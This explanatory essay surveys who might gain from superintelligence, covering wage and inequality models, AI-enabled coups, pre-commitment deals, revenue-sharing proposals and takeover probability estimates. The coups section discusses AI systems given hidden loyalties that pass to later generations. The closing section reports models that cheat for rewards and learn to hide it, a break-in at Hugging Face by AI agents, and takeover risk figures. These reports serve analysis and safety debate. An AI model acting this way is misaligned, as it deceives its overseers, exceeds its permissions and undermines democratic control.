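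### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), but he also expects the labour share of income to fall to zero. His two main assumptions are that AI becomes able to do all valuable work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

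He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because growth would otherwise stall, but people may still do some supplementary work without it.

The cost of replacing workers then limits their pay. Suppose a translator's job takes 1,000 units of compute a year, and each unit could produce $50 of output elsewhere. No firm would pay the translator more than $50,000. If AI already does some of the translation, the translator won't earn much less than that, because hiring one frees compute worth $50,000. People whose work AI doesn't do earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would replace them.

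Better algorithms lower this ceiling only for people whose work becomes cheaper to replace relative to other work. If every job needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and everyone's ceiling would stay the same.

Once AI can do all bottleneck work, output is roughly the value of what computers produce plus the value of what people produce. Suppose total wages were 50 before AGI and people's work is worth 60 afterwards:

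| Output from computers | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60% |
| 400 | 60 | 13% |
| 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |

Wages are 20% higher than before AGI in every row, but they no longer rise with the economy.

Compute is still far from this abundant. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, today's computers match the computation of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, in a world of about eight billion people. The labour share would fall sooner if AI needed much less computation than a brain does.

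Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers as a group could earn more by moving to a zone without AGI and producing things the old way, so a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much. The argument fails if AI companies would outbid the zone for the land or energy it needs, though Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

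Restrepo also shows only that wages after AGI would not fall below those in an economy with no compute. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages likewise never fall below what people would earn without machines. But their model starts with machines already doing about 61% of tasks, which raises the value of the work left to people. Today's workers therefore earn much more than they would without machines, and they could lose a lot before their wages fell to the minimum in Restrepo's model.

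Even if total wages rise, some people may lose. If AI can do a job but compute is too scarce to use it everywhere, wages adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful and researchers suddenly work out how to automate the last task that a group of workers can do, their pay drops at once. Workers whose tasks AI still cannot do may temporarily earn much more.

Restrepo argues that AI might never take over much of today's work. People who kept the remaining jobs would have familiar work but could not count on rising pay. Fortune (2026) reported his argument as a stronger claim, a prediction that AI won't take over most human work.

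### Why inequality among owners could keep growing

In both models, most of the income eventually goes to whoever owns the machines. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world in which machines do all the work.

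When the rich accumulated capital in the past, the return on it fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. The return fell because capital needed workers to use it, and a third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied. Capital's share of income has ranged from 20% to 40% in rich countries, and Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100%.

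Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce robots or computers.

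Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving more or earning higher returns, inequality would keep rising. For example, if rich families' fortunes grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 7%, everyone would get richer, but the ratio of rich families' wealth to everyone else's would double about every 25 years.

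Rich investors can already buy investments that other people can't, such as shares in young AI companies that have not gone public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. AI might narrow the gap in returns between rich investors and everyone else by making it easier to pool small savings. But it could also stop people from becoming rich by founding companies, which is one of the main ways that new fortunes are made. If AI systems founded the companies instead, the fortunes would go to the systems' owners and then to their heirs.

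Which owners gain most might also change over time. Korinek and Suh think owners of compute could earn very high returns at first and ordinary ones once there is enough of it. Owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time, but think it would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the world.

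### Could labour keep a large share?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but thinks a rise to 100% requires extreme assumptions. Investors would have to keep finding it worthwhile to add machines, however many they already had. Rapid progress makes this harder because old machines become obsolete.

For example, suppose savers want a return of 5% a year and a chip loses 30% of its value each year because better chips come out. The chip has to earn 35% a year to be worth buying. If adding more chips pushed their earnings below 35%, investors would stop adding them, and capital's share might settle at 70%. Korinek and Suh get unlimited growth partly because they assume that machines will earn 50% a year once they can do everything, and lose only 10% of their value each year. If machines lost 46% or more a year and Korinek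 and Suh's other numbers stayed the same, growth would stop.

This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share of income would fall to zero, but the share could still halve, from 60% to 30%. A positive share wouldn't guarantee decent wages either. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model with scarce minerals, capital stops accumulating and labour keeps some share of income, but wages stagnate at a low level.

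Albrecht also says labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for people. That seems wrong, because a worker would still be worth as much as a machine that does the same work. Wages would fall to zero only if the machines cost nothing to use.

People might also get tired of what machines make. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers someone whose satisfaction from K machine-made goods and L human-made goods is

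10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Each extra good of either kind is worth less to the buyer than the one before. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more good is worth to the buyer, labour's share of spending is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. At that point, machine-made goods are so plentiful that people spend nearly all their money on human-made ones.

The essay still concludes that the labour share will probably approach zero, because machines could keep producing new kinds of goods that people aren't tired of yet. Even if labour kept a large share, most of it might go to a few top entertainers, leaving typical workers with very little.

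### Would developers keep the gains or pass them on?

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices. His figure covers only profits above the normal return on investment, which investors also earned. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gains at first, but that their extra profits then faded by about 20% a year.

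A simple formula roughly reproduces his result. If an innovation's benefits last forever, the innovator's share of their total value is

initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + rate at which extra profits fade)

The discount rate is how much less people value a gain for each year they have to wait for it. If it is 9%, the formula gives:

| Initial share of the gain | Rate at which extra profits fade | Innovator's share of the total gain |
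|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% a year | 2.2% |
| 30% | 20% a year | 9.3% |
| 30% | 50% a year | 4.6% |
| 30% | none | 30% |

An AI developer could keep much more than 2.2% of the gain if it charged high prices and rivals took a long time to catch up. But Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* reports that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 on a broad exam fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (short pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. Some of that fall reflects lower costs, so it doesn't by itself show that developers keep less of the gain. Still, if open-weight models stay only months behind the best models, a developer can't charge much for capabilities that are a year old.

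Economies of scale could help the leading AI companies. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, makes the general argument, without measurements, that an AI model costs a lot to develop but little to copy, and that more use can make it better. If a model costs $10 billion a year to develop and one cent per task to run, a company that handles a trillion tasks a year has an average cost of two cents per task, while one that handles 100 billion has an average cost of 11 cents. The larger company could charge five cents, make a large profit and still undercut its rival.

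But if both companies handled a trillion tasks, each could gain customers by cutting its price towards one cent, and neither would recover its development costs. The same costs can therefore lead to a very profitable monopoly or a price war that mostly benefits users.

Nordhaus's estimate may not apply to superintelligence. Most innovators earn money by selling a product, but the developer of a superintelligence could instead use it to design drugs, trade shares and run factories, and keep the profits. Users would still gain from better products, but competition among AI developers would lower prices less if only one had a system that good.

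### What has happened so far

Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to look for early effects of AI on jobs. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The gap remained when they compared workers within the same firm. In their August 2026 update the gap was 19%, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

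Other economists doubt that AI explains much of the gap, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within a firm weakens these explanations, but they could still hold if firms in trouble cut junior technical jobs first. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no clear disruption of the American labour market as a whole. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours.

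These findings can all be true. A fall in hiring among young programmers would hardly show up in national totals, and Humlum and Vestergaard's method is better at detecting changes for people who already have jobs. Both studies that found little effect also date from 2025, before companies had today's most capable AI agents. In the call-centre study that Agrawal and colleagues discuss, AI helped novices most, but a firm whose novices get more done may hire fewer of them.

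Anthropic's flotation gave some of its owners large gains on paper. *Fourteen to One*, a newsletter essay (Herbst 2026), reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, the largest flotation on record, and that its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Herbst relays a chart by the financier Steven Rattner that values the stakes of about 5,300 founders and employees at $433 billion at that day's close, or about $82 million each on average. The founders held $163 billion of this. The total is about the same as the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, which the chart puts at $432 billion.

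This comparison is rough, because the shares fell by 8.5% the next day and the staff could not all sell at the quoted price. Also, the poorest third's total is low partly because many of those households have large debts. But even half of $433 billion would be a huge sum for so few people.

It does not show that they gained more than users did. If the $433 billion were 2.2% of the value Anthropic's products will eventually create, everyone else would get about $19 trillion. Nobody has measured that value, and the share price reflects only the profits investors expect.

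Wealth was also becoming more concentrated long before AI companies became valuable. The richest 1% of American households held 22.8% of the nation's wealth in 1989 and 32.5% by mid-2026, while the poorer half's share fell from 3.5% to 2.3%, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by Herbst. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that AI will do more damage because it is arriving in such an unequal society. He thinks the progressive taxes and strong regulation of the 1950s would probably have contained the harm.

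All of this evidence comes from a period in which people still do most of the work and AI companies still compete closely, and none of it measures superintelligence.

### Which assumptions favour each group?

| Main gainer | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Workers | Some valuable tasks always need people, and capital accumulates fast enough to keep labour scarce. Alternatively, people get tired of machine-made goods and keep paying for human work, with the income spread well beyond a few stars. |
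| Owners of machines and compute | Machines can do nearly all work, and their returns stay high enough to cover obsolescence and reward further investment. |
| Owners of land and minerals | Machines become plentiful, but the resources they need do not. |
| Developers and their shareholders | One company stays ahead for years, or uses its best system to take over other industries instead of selling access. |
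| Users | Several developers of similar ability compete on price, or good open-weight models are available, and users have enough income from wages, property or transfers to buy what AI produces. |

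## What could secure a share for people who do not control the systems?

Models of wages and profits usually assume that courts enforce property rights and that governments tax and spend much as they do now. Superintelligence could remove some of governments' reasons for doing so. People who don't control the AI systems would then need something else to protect their share, such as votes that still count, shares in AI companies, or an agreement signed before anyone knew who would win.

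### Why rulers have needed their people

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Drago and Laine, attributes the curse to a fall in what governments earn by investing in people. Suppose it costs a government $120,000 to educate a child, and her education raises her lifetime earnings by $1 million. If the government taxes that at 30%, it gets back $300,000. If AI does most of the work and education raises her earnings by only $100,000, the government gets back $30,000 and loses $90,000 on each child. It might still pay for schools, but only because voters demanded them or officials cared about children. Drago and Laine agree with people who say parents will always want human teachers, but reply that somebody has to pay those teachers.

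Rulers have also needed soldiers. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron could equip much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Armed robots could reverse this change, because a ruler with enough of them would need hardly any soldiers.

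Oil states show what can happen when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people there still live in severe poverty.

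Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, was fighting an insurgency when he took power in 1970. So people can get a share without being economically useful if their rulers fear them. But Drago and Laine doubt a threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could use surveillance to find rebels early and drones to defeat them. A ruler who pays people to stay peaceful can also stop paying once he feels safe.

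They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries partly because demand for oil may fall, but AI will not run out. Oil states also still have to pay human soldiers and officials, whereas AI could replace them.

### Do institutions only follow incentives?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has replied that such arguments treat institutions as if they only served capital. Norway supports his case. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its people are among the best off in the world. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly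 strong democracies did not.

Pensioners are another example. Rich democracies spend huge sums on them even though they will never work again, largely because pensioners vote. This is decent evidence that a group can keep its share after employers stop needing its labor. But pensioners have working relatives, and younger taxpayers accept the cost partly because they expect to grow old too. AI companies that paid most of the taxes would have no such reason to support everyone else.

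Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, make the more general case that market economies under democratic government are the best way to navigate the far future. They argue that writers who warn of permanent catastrophe underestimate liberal societies, which have come through similar predicted crises before. That record is some evidence for their view, but liberal societies needed their citizens as workers and soldiers during every earlier crisis, so it is weaker evidence about a world in which they no longer do.

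In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the programmer Fernando Borretti doubts that democracy would last if governments no longer needed their voters. He accepts that democracies might survive, but mostly out of inertia, which he calls a fragile arrangement. Such an arrangement could still last a long time, and if it lasted 50 years, it would protect most people alive today for the rest of their lives.

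Competition between countries could shorten that time. Drago and Laine say that a country that taxed AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that didn't. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size that could each grow by 20% a year, but one supports its people with money it could have invested and grows by 18% instead. After 20 years, its economy would be 27 times its starting size and its rival's would be 38 times. That gap of nearly 30% might not matter much if the smaller economy's country had nuclear weapons or strong allies.

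Drago and Laine say that incentives tend to win in the long run but do not settle everything, because cultures and governments have a lot of inertia. They therefore want developers to build technologies that keep people economically useful, spread power more widely and improve institutions. This would help most if AI stayed short of superintelligence, because it is hard to see how a tool could keep a person competitive with a system that works better without her help.

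### Would shares in AI companies protect their owners?

Someone who expects wages to collapse might try to buy shares in AI companies first. The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* criticises an extreme version of this idea, that today's AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. It attributes this version to Dwarkesh Patel and Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, and says it shows a lack of imagination about the future.

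Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026) sets out the argument against relying on shares. He assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work better and more cheaply than people. Machines then run the economy, the state enforces property rights, and shareholders do nothing that the economy or the state needs. They don't manage the companies and, unlike the old aristocracies, they don't fight in the army or staff the government.

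In a serious war, the state might want the owners' factories. Today, when a government takes property, people later work and invest less if they expect to lose the results. But an aligned AI system would be just as productive under a new owner. The state could therefore take the companies without damaging them, and the former owners would have no army to resist with.

Borretti's argument is a strong one against treating a share certificate as protection in itself, and it fits Christiano's warning that a dominant firm could have its assets seized. But the argument depends on rich people having little political power, and Borretti admits he probably can't convince readers of that in one essay. Rich people pay for election campaigns and own newspapers, and many politicians hold shares themselves. The US government took over dozens of companies' plants during the Second World War and later gave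 them back, although it still needed people to run them then.

He also argues that the politicians and generals would lose power. People are slower than AI systems and need sleep, so a state that left humans out of its decisions would have an advantage in a war. If he is right, even the government's control of the companies would be temporary, and the result would resemble the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

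*Against the Permanent Underclass*, another forum post, raises the same difficulty for the owners. It predicts that returns on capital will rise sharply for a time and that many people may suffer, but argues that the owners probably could not make their position permanent, because they would need somebody to protect their property, hold a monopoly on violence and keep the computers running.

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thinks property rights could survive. AI companies write specifications for how their systems should behave. If future systems followed these as intended, they might not redistribute everyone's wealth or obey the chief executive's every order. An AI army built to follow the law could then protect a small shareholder better than human soldiers, because nobody could bribe it. But most shareholders have no say in the specification, so they would depend on the people who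 write it.

### How could a small group take power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what those people, or a head of state, might do. Even dictators need others to cooperate. The August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because Soviet forces would not attack the Russian parliament. AI systems that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would remove this check. Davidson and his co-authors think a very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup in an established democracy.

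One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president might push for military systems to put his orders first, despite legal limits, and competition with other countries might rush the armed forces into accepting them. Loyal systems in the civil service could help him watch opponents and spread propaganda. After a coup, strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and he could even replace the people who had helped him.

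Loyalty could also be secret, with a system appearing to serve the law while advancing the interests of one person or group. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies, especially once AI has replaced their employees. A chief executive could then have the company's AI make the next generation loyal to him or her without any other human knowing, and each generation could pass the loyalty on.

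The last danger is exclusive access, where a few company leaders or officials might have superhuman AI help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks before anyone else did. They could gradually gather power until they could stage a coup, even if the AI had no built-in loyalty to them.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies set and enforce rules on what their systems may do and for whom, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and give several outside parties access to their best models. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

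Buying from more suppliers makes it less likely that the entire force is compromised, but more likely that some part of it is. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of selling a system with a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that the entire force is compromised is 10%. With three, it falls to 0.1% (0.1³), but the chance that at least one system is compromised rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³). So three suppliers offer better protection than one only if two uncompromised systems can stop a compromised third.

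The other checks have drawbacks too. Sharing the best models more widely would make it harder for one group to keep them to itself, but would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. Auditors would have to find something a skilled designer had hidden. A leader who already commands a loyal AI force can ignore the rules, so the checks have to be working before anyone has such a force.

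### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Rivals can sometimes agree on a division more easily before they know who will win than afterwards. Suppose a weaker country has a 20% chance of ending up with all of the world's future resources and a stronger one has an 80% chance. Each values an outcome at the square root of its share, so the first part of a share matters more to it than the last. The countries could gamble, or they could agree to divide everything 20 to 80:

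| Country | Value of gambling | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 | √0.2 = 0.45 |
| Stronger | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | √0.8 = 0.89 |

Both countries prefer the deal. They would also prefer any other split that gave the weaker country between 4% and 36%, because the weaker country would accept anything above 4% (0.2²) and the stronger one needs at least 64% (0.8²).

The countries also have to agree roughly on the odds. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would want at least 64% of the resources, and no division could satisfy both. Two equally confident countries could make a deal only if each put its own chance at no more than about 71% (0.71² is about half). A country that cared about dominance for its own sake would be even harder to satisfy, since a fifth of the world's resources might be worth very little to it.

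Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a hypothetical deal like this between the United States and China. Individuals could make deals too, in which people who are comfortable with risk insure the wealth of people who aren't. For example, a worker might pay an investor a small amount now in return for a payout if AI makes her labour worthless.

A second Forethought essay, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, points out that the start of an intelligence explosion may be the last time the parties share this ignorance. After that, any deal would reflect how much power each side has. There might also be little time to negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

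Early deals are also dangerous because people could sign away their future before they understood what it was worth, and if they could no longer earn wages, they might never recover. The essay therefore suggests requiring people to show that they understand the terms, capping the fraction of future resources they can stake, and allowing deals to be cancelled if they were clearly misconceived when made.

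The biggest problem, as with the deal that Aschenbrenner imagines, is that the winner has no reason to keep its promise. In the example, once the stronger country has won, it gets 1 by keeping everything and only 0.89 by honouring the deal. If the weaker country expects this, it has no reason to give up anything in return for the promise.

Forethought's first essay suggests that enforcement could rely on repeated rounds of growth, AI systems that commit their owners in advance, and third parties. With repeated rounds, each side could stop cooperating if the other cheats, but this works only while each still has something the other wants. A third party would have to be strong enough to make the winner share, and no third party would be if the winner had a decisive strategic advantage.

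That makes AI commitments the most interesting option. Each country could build its systems to hand over the agreed share even if its government later changed its mind. The other country would have to inspect those systems to confirm that they contained no secret instruction to cheat. This would require the same methods as finding secret loyalties in AI systems used within a country, so better audits could help both prevent coups and verify treaties. No one yet has methods reliable enough for a government to stake its future on.

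*Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a meeting where countries would draft treaties before any of them had an irreversible lead. The treaties would cover limits on AI development, newly available resources such as those in space, the protection of democracy, and people's economic power once labour no longer provides it. Only countries that had verifiably paused development could send delegates. This would reward countries for pausing, but a country that expected to win would give up the most by attending.

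### Three ways to share the gains

AI companies could also promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a contract for this, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. Signing it would cost a company little today because such profits are unlikely, and it could earn the company goodwill.

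Suppose the clause took 20% of profits above that level. With world output at $100 trillion, a company that made $5 trillion a year would owe 20% of $4 trillion, or $800 billion. Shared among eight billion people, that is $100 each. If world output grew to $1,000 trillion and the company made $500 trillion, it would owe $98 trillion, or more than $12,000 each. So the clause would matter most in extreme cases, when a court would also find it hardest to make the company pay.

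The clause would bind only the companies that signed it, and no leading developer appears to have done so. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of roughly a quarter of the company instead. This suggests that a company may renegotiate its promise once the profits seem likely.

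Bostrom's 2025 proposal, Open Global Investment, would let people anywhere buy shares in the companies developing AGI, under rules set by the country that hosts them. Companies would have to keep their shares open to outsiders, and the host government would have to respect foreigners' ownership. If many Chinese savers and institutions owned part of the leading American company, China would lose less if that company won. In the moratorium model, this would lower W and make a pause easier to sustain.

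No government appears to have adopted the proposal. Ordinary stock markets already do part of what Bostrom wants, and Anthropic's listing let the public buy shares in one of the leading developers. But someone who invests $100 in a company whose value grows 100-fold ends up with $10,000, while someone with no savings gets nothing. This scheme also depends more than the other two on governments continuing to respect property rights, an assumption Borretti rejects.

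A public fund could hold shares for people who can't afford them. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one for the United States, and President Trump has announced plans for a public stake in AI companies. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reported in June that neither plan settled who would run the fund, whether it would vote its shares, or how the money would reach households. OpenAI was then worth more than $850 billion, and a 5% stake in it would have been worth about $125 for each American, so such a fund would support people only if the companies became far more valuable.

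In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) suspect that AI companies like the idea of such a fund for the wrong reasons. They argue that the owners expect to get back more than they give up, because a government that holds shares in their companies will want to protect them. Drago and Laine's argument suggests a related problem, since a government living off its AI shares would need its taxpayers less. Schneier and Sanders would prefer to tax the energy that AI companies use and to have governments build AI of their own.

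A basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, could come from a fund or from taxes. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, or roughly 13% of what the country now produces. If the economy grew tenfold, the same payment would take 1.3% of output. After rapid growth, making sure that governments kept paying would therefore be harder than finding the money. No country appears to have adopted a basic income paid for by AI.

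Alaska shows how weak such a promise can be. It has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and Alaska's supreme court later upheld the cut. But Alaskans could still vote, and they have kept a dividend of some size ever since. A national fund would also leave out most of the world, including people who lost their jobs to AI developed in another country.

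### Where the US–China talks stand

Any early deal between leading states would have to include the United States and China. In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The Chinese text says "AI".

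The next round was due in November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent then said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

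Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could manage. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments are confident of winning, there may be no division of the gains that would satisfy them both.

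The US and China are also still competing. Two days before the Shenzhen summit began, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has announced anything that would divide the gains from superintelligence or bind whichever of them wins.

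The military agreement might make an accidental war less likely, which would benefit people in both countries. It would do little to prevent a coup, because a human would still be involved in the decision if a president ordered an AI army to seize power.

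## How likely is each outcome, according to those who have put numbers on it?

A takeover by whoever commands the AI is one of the few outcomes whose probability someone has estimated route by route. Most other published estimates are for vaguer outcomes, and many people who write about superintelligence give no numbers.

### Control by fewer than 25 people

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, the forum user nonplus estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

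Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. The main reason their share isn't larger is that a government would probably notice a company on its territory gaining that much power, and could step in. That check disappears if the head of government is part of the plan, which helps explain why the partnership is one of the two largest routes.

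nonplus warns that the ranges around these figures are wide, and that they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model like that can keep the arithmetic consistent, but it adds no evidence of its own.

The two assumptions matter a lot. If there is a 60% chance that both hold, the chance that they hold and a tiny group takes control is about 14% (0.6 × 23%). Two people could agree with nonplus about politics and still get different totals. Suppose both think superintelligence is 90% likely this century. One thinks researchers would then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, and gets about 10%. The other puts that chance at 90% and gets about 19%. Progress on alignment therefore makes this danger more likely, because a tiny group can rule through AI only if the AI obeys it.

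These totals are also minimums, since a small group might seize power with AI that falls short of superintelligence. The other 77% includes some bad outcomes, because the definition excludes rule by a junta of 100 people or by a party with a million members.

*concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another forum post, puts more than 50% on the current trajectory leading to stable autocracy by default, meaning if nobody changes course. Its author ran a simulation in which the chance to intervene ends around 2027, and expects to be wrong in specific ways. The estimate could be right even if autocracy never comes, because people might change course. It also covers autocracies of any size.

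Few people can check either estimate. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration* that it knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce this risk.

### What 272 experts thought

The largest study to cover concentrated power is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks, but estimated severity only for those they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

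On average, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are, and an 11% chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards. For AI that pursues the wrong goals, the figures were about 17% and 9%.

The 18% and the 23% from nonplus measure different things, though the figures are close. The study defined catastrophic harm as harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to democracy on the scale of a civilisation. That financial threshold is less than half of what Amazon alone plans to spend on capital projects this year. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe from power centralisation without expecting anybody to control the future. The study's definition of power centralisation also included unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality, and no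 part of the definition required superintelligence.

Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% around the 18% average. It measures how much that average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far those experts might be wrong as a group.

The experts may have been too pessimistic. Only 20% of the 826 people known to have received an invitation completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. The experts also gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and they did not ask the experts for a combined probability. Still, so many estimates of 10% or more suggest that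 some experts may have used 10% to mean only "possible".

The difference between the two scenarios is probably more useful than the estimates themselves. Practical safeguards cut the estimate for dangerous races between developers by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, but cut the estimate for power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert said this was because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

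### Losing control

Paul Christiano, who once ran safety research at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures on AI takeover in November 2026. Speaking for himself in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes for better policy, but thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

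He bases his view on how companies train AI. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to pursue them and sometimes cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to hide it better. He thinks the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would. It mainly lacked agents that treated people as obstacles and sought full control.

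In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%. That figure covered every way that development might go, while his later estimate of about 50% covers only the fastest, so it would be wrong to say that his estimate has more than doubled. He also wrote that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another without having learned anything new.

Others have estimated the chance of extinction, a narrower outcome than takeover, since people could survive a takeover. Members of the AI Futures Project, the group around Kokotajlo, put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10–30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.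 He has said that his own instinct is above 50%, but that he gives a lower figure because other well-informed people disagree with him.

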